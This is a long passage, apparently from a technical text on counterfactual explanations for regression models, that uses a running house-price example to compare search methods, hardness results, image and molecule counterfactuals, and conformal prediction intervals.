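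The original NICE starts only from cases that the model classified correctly, so that the explanation doesn't rest on an error. No prediction of a continuous quantity is exactly right, so Dandl and colleagues replaced this condition with a maximum error. In their retinol example, they allow an error of up to 0.5 nanograms per millilitre, which is very strict for concentrations in the hundreds. Raising the patient's beta-carotene level was enough to bring the prediction above 500. The default maximum is half the median error in the data, according to the package's manual, *Counterfactual Explanations* (Dandl and Hofheinz 2026). This limit rules out at least half of the cases as starting points, and if none of the rest has a suitable prediction, NICE returns only a warning.

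### Keeping several goals apart

Both Wachter's objective and NICE require someone to decide in advance how to trade one goal against another. Multi-objective counterfactuals, or MOC, which Dandl and others introduced in 2020, postpones that decision. It tries to minimise four quantities at once:

- the distance of the prediction from the target interval
- the Gower distance from the original case
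- the number of changed features
- the distance from the nearest real cases

MOC is a genetic algorithm. It starts with a population of altered cases, 20 by default, and favours changes to features that strongly affect the prediction. In each generation it combines some of the cases, changes others at random and resets some features to their original values. It keeps the undominated cases, those for which no other case is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. After 175 generations by default, it returns all the undominated cases it has found.

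Some of these miss the target. An extension of 10 m² brings the owner's house to only 370, but is a smaller change than 20 m², so neither option dominates. Dandl and colleagues give the example of a bank customer whose probability of being a good credit risk was 38.2%. They asked for at least 60% and told MOC to penalise anything lower. It returned 53 cases, of which only 22 reached 60%. All 22 reduced the loan. In one, borrowing 5,220 less was enough to raise the probability to 67.8%.

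The package offers all three methods for regression. The user can enter the desired outcome as a number or an interval, but an interval is more practical for WhatIf and NICE because the data may contain no case with a prediction of exactly 400. MOC lets the user fix features, cap the number of changes and set limits for each numerical feature. These limits default to the lowest and highest values in the data. For any result, the package can count how many of the changed features could be returned to their original values without losing the desired prediction. A positive count means that the explanation includes at least one unnecessary change.

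Dandl and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, with five types of model and ten cases from each dataset. MOC's answers changed the fewest features and stayed closest to the original cases. NICE's answers were closer to real data than MOC's, and NICE ranked a close second on a measure that combines the criteria. WhatIf changed the most features but was the fastest. With 100 features, NICE took about twice as long as MOC, because the extended version they tested had to evaluate up to 5,050 altered cases for each of three scoring measures.

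MOC's lead is not surprising, because the test criteria were also the quantities it minimises. More importantly for the owner, all six datasets had two classes and the target was always the other side of 50%, so the benchmark doesn't show how the methods compare when the target is a narrow interval. With such a target, NICE and WhatIf may find few suitable cases to start from.

### Exact search in trees

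A single regression tree makes the search easy. Each of its end points, or leaves, has a list of conditions and one predicted value, so a program can check them all:

1. Keep the leaves whose value is in the target set.
2. For each of these, change every feature just enough to meet the leaf's conditions.
3. Return the result with the smallest distance from the original.

For the same example tree and a target of at least 390, this gives 115 m², where the price jumps to 395. For at least 400, it gives 160 m², where the price jumps to 405. For exactly 400, no leaf qualifies, which proves that the tree never outputs that price. None of the other methods so far can prove this, since they may fail to find an answer that exists.

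The search becomes difficult again when a model adds up many trees, as most accurate tree models do. The price then depends on which leaf the house reaches in every tree. A hundred trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. No house could match most of these, but there is no simple procedure for identifying the rest. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the known results for classifiers. Finding a counterfactual for a single decision tree takes polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with the size of the tree, but for sums of trees the problem is NP-hard, so a fast exact method almost certainly doesn't exist.

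One shortcut is feature tweaking, which Dandl and colleagues use to show how to extend their package. It takes each tree that votes against the desired class, finds a small change to the input that would reverse its vote, and keeps the changes that also reverse the whole ensemble's decision. It can miss solutions that require a compromise between trees. It also doesn't carry over directly to boosted regression, where each tree adds only part of the price and no single tree outputs a value near 400.

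Another option is to approximate a complicated model with a simple tree. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* describes LORE, which generates artificial cases around the one being explained, fits a decision tree to the model's outputs for them, and reads both factual and counterfactual rules from the tree. The small tree is easy to search, but the input it suggests may not give the desired number in the original model, so one should run that model on the input before showing it to anyone.

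### How hard the search can be

Spooner and colleagues prove that deciding whether the model would price any house at 400 or more is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that a proposed house is easy to check by running the model, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly, and a fast algorithm for this problem would also solve many famous hard problems quickly. They prove this by showing that a model can encode a logical puzzle so that its output falls in the target set only when the input solves the puzzle.

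Their other result concerns potentials, the curves that score outputs instead of dividing them at a threshold. Finding a local optimum, where following the slope of the potential brings no further improvement, is CLS-complete. Problems in CLS (continuous local search) always have a solution that a downhill search will eventually reach, but no known method is fast for all of them. Finding the best input overall is at least as hard.

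Artelt and colleagues show that even finding an answer nearly as good as the best can be computationally intractable for regression models with yes-or-no inputs. For neural networks with a single hidden layer, averages of trees and nearest-neighbour models, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum, unless P = NP, which few experts believe.

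These results describe the worst case. The owner's linear model can be solved by hand, and real models aren't built to encode puzzles. Artelt and colleagues add that the question is largely open for continuous inputs such as floor area, and that explanations from imperfect searches are often useful. They suggest looking for a reasonable counterfactual rather than the best one. But if a company's model is a large ensemble, the company usually can't back up a claim to a customer that "this is the smallest change that would have helped".

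### Learning the model while searching

Running a model can be slow or expensive, and a person outside the company may be able to submit only a few dozen inputs. Bayesian optimisation suits this situation because it uses all the outputs seen so far to decide which input to try next. In the version by Spooner and colleagues, the program fits a Gaussian process to these outputs. This is a statistical model that gives, for every untried input, an expected output and a margin of uncertainty. The program then selects the input with the largest expected improvement,

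E[max(0, ρ(f̂(x)) − ρ*)],

where f̂ is the Gaussian process, ρ the potential and ρ* the best score so far. It runs the real model on that input, adds the result to its data and repeats.

Fitting the Gaussian process directly to the scores ρ(f(x)), which the search maximises, would be simpler but works badly. In the house example, with the peak of the potential at 400, the owner's house, priced at 340, scores 0, and a house of 140 m², priced at 460, scores only 0.07. The two prices are enough to infer that some area in between gives 400, but the two scores give no reason to expect a score of 0.37 between them. In a test on a logistic regression with two features, Spooner and colleagues located the target after seven or eight evaluations by modelling the output, whereas modelling the score had made no real progress after eight.

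In regression, modelling f also lets the program reuse every evaluation it has made if the owner next asks about 380, because the prices don't depend on the foil.

Spooner and colleagues also prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the search converges to the best possible score as the number of evaluations goes to infinity, even for models that are not differentiable. The theorem gives no estimate of how many evaluations a given model will need.

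Their first experiment used a model of incomes. They selected people under 30 whose predicted probability of a high income was at least 90%, then searched for changes that would lower it to 50%. Their method reached the highest scores of the four they compared and needed few evaluations to do so. Random search did better than both a standard gradient-based optimiser and Bayesian optimisation of the score.

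This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model was a logistic regression, for which the formula for linear models gives an exact answer without a search. The objective also contained only the potential and did not penalize distance, and all four methods changed age by an average of 15 to 18 years. The new method changed weekly working hours by 4.2 on average, compared with 10 to 12 for the others, but its changes in age were so large that a person under 30 would be unlikely to see its answers as close to their own case.

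### A taxi ride of 410 metres

The other experiment is a genuine regression problem. Spooner and colleagues trained a boosted tree model to predict the duration of taxi trips in New York and picked a trip of 0.41 km with one passenger at 10 a.m. on a Monday in May. They asked what changes would increase the predicted duration by a given percentage. The search could add up to two passengers, shift the day by up to two days and the time by up to two hours, and vary the distance by up to one standard deviation.

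| Target | Features that may change | Passengers | Day | Hour | Trip length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.16 km | +19.6% |
| +20% | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | +1.12 km | +19.5% |
| +20% | 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1.18 km | +19.9% |
| +20% | 4 | +2 | −2 | +1 | +0.92 km | +20.9% |
| +10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.31 km | +10.1% |
| +50% | 3 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2.45 km | +50.0% |
| +100% | 3 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +3.67 km | +56.7% |
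| +100% | any number | +2 | +2 | +1 | +3.89 km | +57.9% |

The first four rows show that changing fewer features can require a larger change. If only one feature may change, the trip has to be 2.16 km longer, but if the day may change too, 1.12 km is enough. With three features the added length rises slightly to 1.18 km, because the search was maximising the potential rather than minimising the changes.

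The answer for +10% is the strangest, because the model predicts that the trip would take longer if it were only 100 metres long. Spooner and colleagues suggest that traffic or location might explain this, and present it as an example of how counterfactuals can help diagnose a model. Another possible cause is that the input describes a trip that can't exist. They calculated each trip's length from its start and end points, so if the model also receives those points, the length can't change on its own.

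No permitted change doubled the predicted duration, and a brute-force check confirmed this. The best result, an increase of about 58%, is still useful because it shows how much the prediction can rise within the ranges the researchers allowed. That change added 3.89 km to the trip, and an even longer trip might well have doubled the predicted duration.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The researchers trained the model to predict the logarithm of the duration, and the percentages may refer to that logarithm, since a trip of more than six times the distance should surely take more than 20% longer. If duration is measured in seconds, a 20% higher logarithm would turn a three-minute trip into one of about eight and a half minutes.

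### Constraints and sets of answers

The owner can't move his house, so he would hold its location constant. If the plot also has no room for an extension, he can change only the number of bathrooms, and he would need three more. Each constraint makes the answer more relevant, but the remaining features usually have to change more, and with enough constraints no solution is left.

People often don't state such constraints until they see an answer that violates one. This is the main argument for offering several counterfactuals. *P²CE* (2026), a paper on another multi-objective method, also describes offering several as important for meeting individual preferences. Dandl and colleagues extended WhatIf to return several of the nearest cases and NICE to return every altered case that reaches the target. However, the nearest cases may all be very similar, such as five 120 m² houses on the same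 road, which would give the owner five versions of one suggestion.

Wachter and colleagues propose using the local minima that random restarts find as a set of diverse answers. This works only if there are several minima. For a linear model with squared distance there is exactly one, so every restart gives the owner the same house. To get variety, he would have to fix different features in each run or change the distance.

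Averaging is a poor way to summarise a set of answers, because in some models the point between two good answers may miss the target entirely. In the linear model, the average still reaches the target. Halfway between adding 20 m² and adding three bathrooms is adding 10 m² and one and a half bathrooms, which also adds 60, although this combination can't be built. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* treats the candidates as a probability distribution in which closer and more accurate ones are more likely, and shows that Wachter's minimum is its most probable point. In the paper's test on a model of monthly Japanese searches for the manga *One Piece*, with two related search trends as inputs, the average of the candidates had a mean squared error of 29.4 from the target, compared with 1.0 for an estimate of the most probable candidate.

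### Regions instead of points

If the builder adds 19.5 m² instead of 20, the predicted price of the owner's house is 398.5, which is still below the threshold. When the target is a threshold, the nearest counterfactual lies right at the edge of the target set, so even a tiny shortfall makes it fail. The *One Piece* experiment also measured this weakness. When the researcher made small random changes to the most probable counterfactuals, the prediction stayed near the target 49% of the time. With counterfactuals chosen to limit the worst outcomes, it stayed near the target 76% of the time, but these counterfactuals were about 50% farther from the original inputs.

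A method can also return a whole region of inputs that all reach the target, instead of moving the point away from the edge. *Counterfactual Explanation Analytics* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates one such system, FACET, on loan decisions. FACET's regions are boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each feature. One applicant whose co-applicant has no income learns that an income between $1,752 and $2,322 would lead to approval, provided the other features are also within their limits. The user can lock features, set acceptable ranges, require a minimum width for each range and rank the features by how hard they are to change. FACET calculates many boxes in advance and indexes them, so it can answer a revised request almost immediately.

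FACET explains classifiers, but the idea also works for regression if the target is an interval. For a linear model, the price varies across a box by

Σᵢ |wᵢ| × (width of the range for feature i),

and this total can't exceed the width of the target interval. If the owner accepts any price from 390 to 410 and only the area varies, the range can be 6.7 m² wide, from 116.7 to 123.3 m². If the location also varies by 2 km, that uses up 8 of the 20, and only 4 m² remain for the area. For a target of exactly 400, no feature that affects the price can have any range at all while the others stay fixed, so the region shrinks to a point. For 400 or more, the area can have a lower limit of 120 m² and no upper limit.

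Calculating regions in advance is harder for regression than for classification. A lender's applicants all want the same outcome from its classifier, so the same boxes serve everyone, but owners may ask about different prices, such as 400 and 385. A single regression tree avoids the problem because each leaf is already a box with a fixed price, and a program can select the leaves that match each new target. If a model's output varies continuously, the boxes change with the target. A program would then have to recalculate them for each target, or store the range of prices in each box and accept that some boxes will contain prices both above and below the target.

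## Counterfactuals for images and other complex inputs

The owner understands each of his house's three features. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 features, because each pixel has a brightness value for red, green and blue, and no single value means anything to a person. A program can search for a counterfactual photograph in the same way as a counterfactual house, but the result usually explains nothing.

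### Why a search over pixels fails

Suppose a model estimates people's ages from photographs with 196,608 brightness values each, and changing any one value by one level out of 255 moves the estimate by 0.0003 years. If a search changes every value by one level in the direction that raises the estimate, the effects add up to 196,608 × 0.0003, or about 59 years. The model's estimate for a 20-year-old rises from 20 to 79, although nobody could tell the two photographs apart.

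The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that resembles a real one but gets a wrong output. The same minimisation produces both adversarial examples and counterfactuals, but Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that only adversarial examples have to be inputs the model gets wrong.

Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by imagining a model that never makes mistakes. It would have counterfactuals, since other inputs would still get other outputs, but no adversarial examples. Real models make mistakes, mostly on inputs unlike their training data. Those data cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, so the nearest image with a different output is probably one on which the model is unreliable. The usual remedy is to restrict the search for counterfactuals to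 realistic images.

### Searching among realistic images

One way to produce realistic counterfactual images is to use an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. The possible codes form the latent space. Because the decoder has learned to produce images like those in its training data, a small change to the code usually gives another realistic image.

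Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, follow the slope of the model's output in the coordinates of a generative model, a network that produces examples resembling its training data. In a talk, Gerken (2022) reported that, for a hair-colour classifier, searching in these coordinates gave counterfactuals with blonde hair, while searching over pixels gave adversarial examples. The researchers also tried the method on a regression model that counts people in pictures of a shopping mall. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, point out that this search only pushed the count up or down, without aiming for a particular number.

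### Separating the target from everything else

A search through codes can change features irrelevant to the question. Zhao and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the predicted number out of the code. In one of their tests, a regressor estimates how far a handwritten digit has been rotated, from 0 to 45 degrees. A good counterfactual should change the angle but keep the handwriting and stroke thickness.

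They train four networks on the original inputs, paired with the regressor's predictions rather than the true values:

- The encoder turns an input x into a code z.
- The adversarial regressor tries to work out the prediction f(x) from z.
- The decoder rebuilds x from z and f(x) together.
- The discriminator tries to distinguish rebuilt inputs from real ones.

The encoder and decoder learn by minimising

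L = L_rec − λ₁L_adv − λ₂L_disc,

where L_rec is the error in rebuilding x, and L_adv and L_disc are the errors of the adversarial regressor and the discriminator. The minus signs reward the encoder for making the adversarial regressor fail, so it removes information about the prediction from z. The decoder needs that information to rebuild x, and gets it from f(x).

Once training is complete, explaining a prediction takes four steps:

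1. Encode the case to obtain z.
2. Choose a number y between the current prediction and the target, y = (1 − α)f(x) + αy*.
3. Decode z together with y.
4. Run the original regressor on the result, and try other values of α until its output is close enough to the target.

For the owner's house, the encoder would store whatever doesn't reveal the price, and the decoder would combine this with 400 instead of 340.

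Zhao and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones on rotated digits, used-car prices and house sales in King County, which includes Seattle. The first uses gradient descent in an autoencoder's latent space. The second changes the inputs directly, moving them towards a typical case, or prototype, of the target class. The third uses reinforcement learning to train a network that proposes changes. The table gives the results for houses and the success rate for digits.

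| Method | Digits: target reached | Houses: target reached | Seconds per house | Reconstruction error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement | 90.3% | 91.2% | 0.008 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Latent gradient descent | 84.2% | 71.2% | 3.5 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| Prototypes | 75.3% | 67.5% | 2.2 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 85.3% | 0.095 | 0.87 | 1.0 |

The reconstruction error measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the suggested house, so a low value suggests that the house is realistic. The disentanglement method was the fastest, reached the target most often and gave the most realistic answers on all three datasets, but its houses were the farthest from the originals.

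Some of its lead comes from how the comparison was set up. The reported times leave out the training of the four networks, and the reconstruction error favours answers that come from a decoder. The software for the prototype and reinforcement learning methods handled only classes, so Zhao and colleagues sorted the outputs into 20 bins for those methods. Their figures for sparsity, which should show how few features change, are hard to trust. They define sparsity as the sum of the absolute changes, which can never be smaller than the straight-line distance, yet the reported sum is smaller in nine of their twelve comparisons.

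They acknowledge that their method's sparsity is low, which is unsurprising for houses. If expensive houses in the data tend to be larger, have more bathrooms and lie nearer the centre, a decoder given the number 400 will probably change all three features.

### Two diffusion methods for predicted age

Ha and Bender use diffusion models, which produce more detailed images than most autoencoders. Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε,

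xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε,

where αₜ shrinks as the step number t grows, so later steps contain more noise. A network learns to reverse the process. If it starts from pure noise, it generates a new image. If it starts from a slightly noisy photograph, it returns nearly the same photograph, but without details that look unlike its training data.

Both of their methods take a reference value ỹ and change the image x′ to minimise

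(r(x′) − ỹ)²,

where r is the regressor. They stop when the prediction is within 0.05 of ỹ. Ages are on a scale from 0 to 1, so if 1 stands for 100 years, the tolerance is five years. A user who asks what a person would look like at 20 or at 80 sets ỹ to 0.2 or 0.8. Strictly speaking, the answer shows a face that the regressor would estimate to be that old, which may not be how the person will look.

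The pixel method adds a little noise to the photograph, removes it with the diffusion model and runs the regressor on the cleaned image. It then adjusts the original pixels to bring the prediction closer to ỹ, and repeats these steps. The cleaning filters out most of the invisible changes that would make an adversarial example. Finally, the method keeps only the areas that changed most and blends them into the photograph. Ha and Bender had to leave out the usual distance penalty because it kept the predicted age from changing enough.

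The latent method uses a diffusion autoencoder, which gives each image one code for its overall content, such as face shape, and another for fine detail. The search changes only the content code, with a small penalty on the sum of absolute changes, and the decoder then regenerates the whole image.

One test of both methods used artificial images of a red square on a grey background, with a regressor that estimates how red the square is. A perfect counterfactual would change only the square's colour. Another test used photographs of celebrities, with a regressor trained on more than 500,000 other faces. The reference age was 80 for young faces and 10 for old ones.

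| Measure | Pixel method | Latent method |
|---|---|---|
| Squares: error in the square's colour | 0.13 | 0.167 |
| Squares: change in the background | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| Faces: attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Faces: recognisable as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Faces: FID, a measure of realism (lower is better) | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Faces: disagreement with a second age model | 0.260 | 0.184 |

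The pixel method changes less, mainly adding wrinkles to faces or smoothing the skin. The latent method gives more realistic faces but also alters their shape, the colour of the teeth and the accessories. Both methods have a far worse FID than the 1.45 scored by the classifier method from which Ha and Bender developed the pixel method. Ha and Bender expected this, because a classifier's counterfactual only has to cross the boundary between young and old, while theirs may have to add 60 years.

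The disagreement with the second age model, which has the same architecture but was trained separately, is more worrying. If the scale covers 100 years, the two models' estimates for the finished images differ by an average of 26 years for the pixel method and 18 for the latent method, while Ha and Bender put such regressors' usual error at about five years. Much of what changed the first model's estimate therefore had little effect on the second's. The cause may be invisible changes, or visible ones, such as an earring, that only the first model associates with age. An auditor would want to know about the visible ones, but the measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

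### Glasses, earrings and five ages

The latent method often added glasses to raise the regressor's predicted age for a young person. To check whether glasses affected the prediction, Ha and Bender added them to ordinary photographs with a separate image editor and ran the regressor again. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case, and the effect seemed stronger for men.

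This is better evidence than the counterfactuals themselves, which change many things at once. But the editor repainted the whole area around the eyes, so it may also have changed the skin there. Repainting the same area without glasses would have shown how much the repainting itself contributed.

Ha and Bender also took one face with a predicted age of 20 and asked for several other ages. The latent method's main changes were different each time:

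- For 10, the eyes became rounder and darker, and the neck slimmer.
- For 40, an earring appeared, and the smile and nose changed shape.
- For 60, the jaw and neck changed more, the hair thinned and wrinkles increased.
- For 80, the lips and eyebrows became thinner, and one row of teeth disappeared.

Heatmaps for particular age ranges showed a similar pattern in factual explanations. The linear house model can't show this pattern, because another 20 m² adds 60 whether the price starts at 340 or 400. When a model's important features depend on the range, an explanation of "why 20 rather than 40?" may not explain "why 20 rather than 80?". The example is a single face, so it doesn't show how common this is.

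When the reference value was 20, the age the regressor already predicted, the latent method changed nothing. The pixel method still made small changes because it always runs its final blending step, so those changes reveal nothing about the regressor.

### Molecules and time series

Finding counterfactuals for some complex inputs doesn't require a generator. *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification* (Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich, 2025) explains networks that predict numerical properties of molecules. A small molecule allows so few chemically valid edits that a program can try them all. The program adds, removes or replaces one atom or bond at a time, runs the network on every result, and returns the ten molecules whose predictions differ most from the original's.

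This procedure doesn't use a reference value. A chemist who asked why the prediction was 2 rather than 3 could select the molecules with predictions near 3 from the same list. If the list had none, the program could try two edits at a time, though the list would then be much longer.

Teufel and colleagues also test whether the counterfactuals are true of chemistry as well as of the model. They use logP, which measures how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. They calculate it with a fixed formula, so they can get the correct value even for molecules that are in no dataset. For a molecule with correct value y and predicted value ŷ, the error is ε = |y − ŷ|. They call a counterfactual truthful if its interval from y − ε to y + ε doesn't overlap the corresponding interval for the original molecule.

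Suppose the original has a correct value of 1.9 and a prediction of 2.0, so its interval is 1.8 to 2.0. A counterfactual with a correct value of 2.9 and a prediction of 3.0 has an interval of 2.8 to 3.0 and is truthful. If the counterfactual's correct value were 2.3 instead, its interval would be 1.6 to 3.0, which overlaps the original's, so it would not be truthful.

About 95% of the counterfactuals were truthful when the predictions came from several networks together, compared with 77% for a slightly less accurate single network. These conditions were favourable, because the networks predicted logP almost perfectly and the ten largest predicted changes are the least likely to overlap with the original. For measured properties, checking new molecules this way would require making them.

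Trying every edit doesn't guarantee realistic answers either. For benzoic acid, the top-ranked candidate had a bond between oxygen and nitrogen that didn't occur in the data. A filter based on the model's uncertainty removed it, but kept another unusual molecule whose prediction was badly wrong.

A time series can be edited in too many ways to list. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for input changes that would alter a forecast, and notes that few methods address forecasts of continuous quantities. *ConTex* (2026) trains one network to propose which time points to change in any series, and by how much, so that new cases don't need a separate search.

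### Whether the picture shows the regressor or the generator

The disentanglement method and the latent diffusion method both run the regressor on the decoded result, so the regressor really does give that output for it. The pixel method runs the regressor before the final blending, so the finished picture may get a somewhat different estimate. But even a confirmed output doesn't show which of the visible changes were responsible. Suppose a house-price model ignores bathrooms and uses the rule

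price = 80 + 3 × area − 4 × distance.

The model prices the owner's house at 340. A generator has learned that larger houses usually have more bathrooms, so it suggests a house of 120 m² with two bathrooms. The suggestion is realistic and the model prices it at 400, but the second bathroom has no effect on the price. The owner would wrongly conclude that the number of bathrooms affects the model's price. Removing the second bathroom and running the model again would reveal the mistake, because the price would still be 400.

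The earring at age 40 may have the same cause. Ha and Bender treat it as a sign that the regressor relies on earrings, but they ran a separate test only for glasses. Their autoencoder was trained on another collection of faces, and may have added the earring because adults there wear earrings more often than teenagers do. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) warns that social biases in large image generators can carry over into explanations in this way.

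Researchers have studied the problem mainly in image classifiers. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) uses three methods to turn a handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier labeled all three results as 7s with high confidence, but one looked almost identical to the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and only the one from a generator looked like a 7. The paper distinguishes plausible counterfactuals, which fit the real data, from faithful ones, which fit what the model has learned about the data. A generator trained separately from the model can produce plausible counterfactuals even if the model has learned something quite different.

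*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates medical counterfactuals from the differences between images of patients and of healthy people, without using a classifier. Such images can show how the groups differ, but not what any particular model relies on.

A realistic counterfactual can still be an adversarial example. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether counterfactuals also changed the decision of a second model that had learned to imitate the first. In a test on smiling faces, only 12% of the successful counterfactuals from one diffusion method changed the second model's decision. The paper's own method also uses a diffusion model but searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, and all of its successful counterfactuals changed the second model's decision.

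Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) avoid using a generator in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. Starting from a healthy scan, they find a similar one that the classifier labels as diseased, identify the pixels that led to this label, and move a small patch of the healthy scan towards their values until its label changes. The result may not look like a real disease, but they argue that an audit doesn't require this. An auditor needs to see when a change with no medical meaning makes the classifier report a tumour.

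If a model's age estimate can move by 59 years because of differences that nobody can see, the model has a serious fault, and a method that returns only realistic faces is likely to hide it. This is a reason for caution about removing invisible changes, even though they are a poor answer to someone who asks why a model estimated their age at 20 rather than 80.

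## Explanations that state the model's uncertainty

The formula accounts for every euro between 340 and 400, but the two valuations may not differ as clearly as the owner's question implies. If the model is typically wrong by 50, quite a few houses that it values at 340 will sell for 400 or more. If the owner got his 400 from an estate agent whose estimates are just as rough, the two figures hardly conflict, and the gap may not need an explanation. If the house has just sold for 400, the missing 60 is the model's error, and dividing the prediction among area, bathrooms and distance cannot explain it.

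The model's error matters less when a decision depends on the output itself. If a bank's cut-off is 360, an output of 340 is too low however inaccurate the model is. But anyone who treats the valuation as an estimate of the sale price needs to know how large the errors tend to be.

### An interval from past errors

Conformal prediction, a technique from the 1990s, turns a model's past errors into an interval. Suppose the company sets aside 19 houses whose sale prices it knows and which it didn't use to fit the model. It subtracts each predicted price from the actual one and gets these errors:

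−95, −80, −68, −55, −50, −36, −28, −17, −8, 5, 12, 22, 33, 43, 51, 58, 66, 76, 90

Without their signs, the errors range from 5 to 95, with a median of 50. Adams, Reinert and colleagues (2025), in *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*, give the general rule. For an interval that contains the true value with probability 1 − α, one sorts the n errors by size and takes the one with rank

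⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 90% the rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 90, so the interval for the owner's house is 340 ± 90, or 250 to 430.

If the owner's house comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks when all the errors are sorted by size. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest known error is therefore 18/20. This result holds for any type of model and any distribution of prices, but it requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A rising market breaks this condition, because later houses sell for more than the earlier errors suggest.

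The 90% is also an average over all houses. Adams and colleagues warn that coverage may be considerably lower for some groups, so the intervals could contain the true value for 95% of flats but only 60% of villas. A common remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how hard the case is to predict, which gives unusual houses wider intervals.

### From an interval to a distribution

A conformal predictive system keeps the signs of the errors. Adding each of the 19 errors to 340 gives 19 possible sale prices, from 245 to 430. The actual price is equally likely to fall into any of the 20 gaps below, between and above them. The result is a whole distribution, from which one can read several things:

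- The median is 345, since the tenth error is +5.
- A 90% interval runs from 245 to 430, because one gap in twenty lies below it and one above.
- Sixteen of the values are below 400, so the chance of a price up to 400 is between 80% and 85%. A random number determines the exact figure within that range.

The owner's house therefore has a 15% to 20% chance of selling for more than 400. Over many exchangeable cases, such percentages match how often the predicted outcomes occur, a property that *In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) calls probabilistic calibration.

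### Two kinds of rule from one calibrated model

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrated Explanations for Regression*, build explanations on this distribution. Their method works with any regression model and changes one feature at a time. For the floor area of the owner's house, it would proceed as follows:

1. A small regression tree finds a threshold that divides the houses by area, for example 110 m².
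2. Among the held-out houses on the other side of the threshold, the program finds the areas at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Suppose these are 120, 130 and 155 m².
3. It puts each of these areas into the owner's record, leaves everything else unchanged, and calculates the median and the interval.
4. It averages the three results.

The formula gives prices of 400, 430 and 505 for the three altered houses, an average of 445. With the correction of +5, the average median is 450, and the average interval runs from 350 to 535. The resulting counterfactual rule is that if the area were above 110 m², the price would be about 450, and probably between 350 and 535.

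The factual rule uses the same numbers. Its weight is the calibrated prediction for the real house minus the average prediction for the altered houses, 345 − 450 = −105, so the rule is "area at most 110 m²: −105". For a categorical feature, the program tries every other category.

In an example from California, a random forest, which averages many trees, valued a house at about $285,000, with a 90% interval from $215,000 to $370,000. The most important factual rule attributed a $95,000 reduction to the house's location north of a certain latitude. Under one counterfactual rule, the forest would have valued the house at about $405,000 if the median income had been above a certain level.

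These rules don't fit the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation, because nobody specifies the output in advance. The program changes a feature and reports whatever price results. The owner would have to look through the list for a rule that covers 400, and the rule for areas above 110 m² wouldn't show him that 120 m² is enough. Löfström and colleagues later switched to calling these explanations "alternative" in the abstract of the journal version, which the documentation of their software package calibrated-explanations reproduces.

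The factual weights also lack conservation. They needn't add up to the prediction or to any gap, because each one compares the house with houses on the other side of a different threshold. Löfström and colleagues caution that their weights don't mean the same as SHAP scores. The program can combine two or three conditions in one rule to show how features act together.

### What the intervals around the rules measure

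Each factual weight has its own interval, which the program calculates by subtracting the limits for the altered houses from the median for the real one. For area, the interval is −190 to −5. Suppose the rule for bathrooms compares one bathroom with two, and has a weight of −20 and an interval of −105 to +80.

Löfström and colleagues take an interval that includes zero to mean that the feature may affect the price in either direction. In the owner's model, a bathroom can only raise the price, because the formula always adds 20 for one. The bathroom's effect on the actual sale price isn't necessarily so uncertain either. The interval is wide because it includes all the uncertainty about what one particular house would sell for. Much of that uncertainty comes from things like the view, which would be the same with one bathroom or two, so it would largely cancel out in a comparison.

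In the basic version, every interval also has the same width, 185 for the owner's house, because the same 19 errors determine all of them. So the intervals can't show which feature's effect is better established. The California example has the same limitation, since the interval for the effect of latitude is about $150,000 wide, almost as wide as the interval for the price itself.

The widths vary if the software estimates how hard each house's price is to predict. It offers four such estimates, based on the distances to similar houses, the spread of their prices, the model's errors on them, or the disagreement among the trees of a forest. A factual explanation took between 1.0 and 1.8 seconds with any of these estimates, compared with 0.27 seconds without one.

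The formal guarantee covers only the interval for the real house. Löfström and colleagues explain that the altered houses are artificial and may combine features that never occur together, so the model's errors on held-out cases are not a sound basis for judging its errors on the altered houses. *Conformal Interval Regression (CPS)*, part of the current documentation for the calibrated-explanations package, describes the intervals for individual features as summaries of how the model behaves when its inputs change. It also states that no guarantee holds if the data drift over time.

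### Asking for the chance of reaching 400

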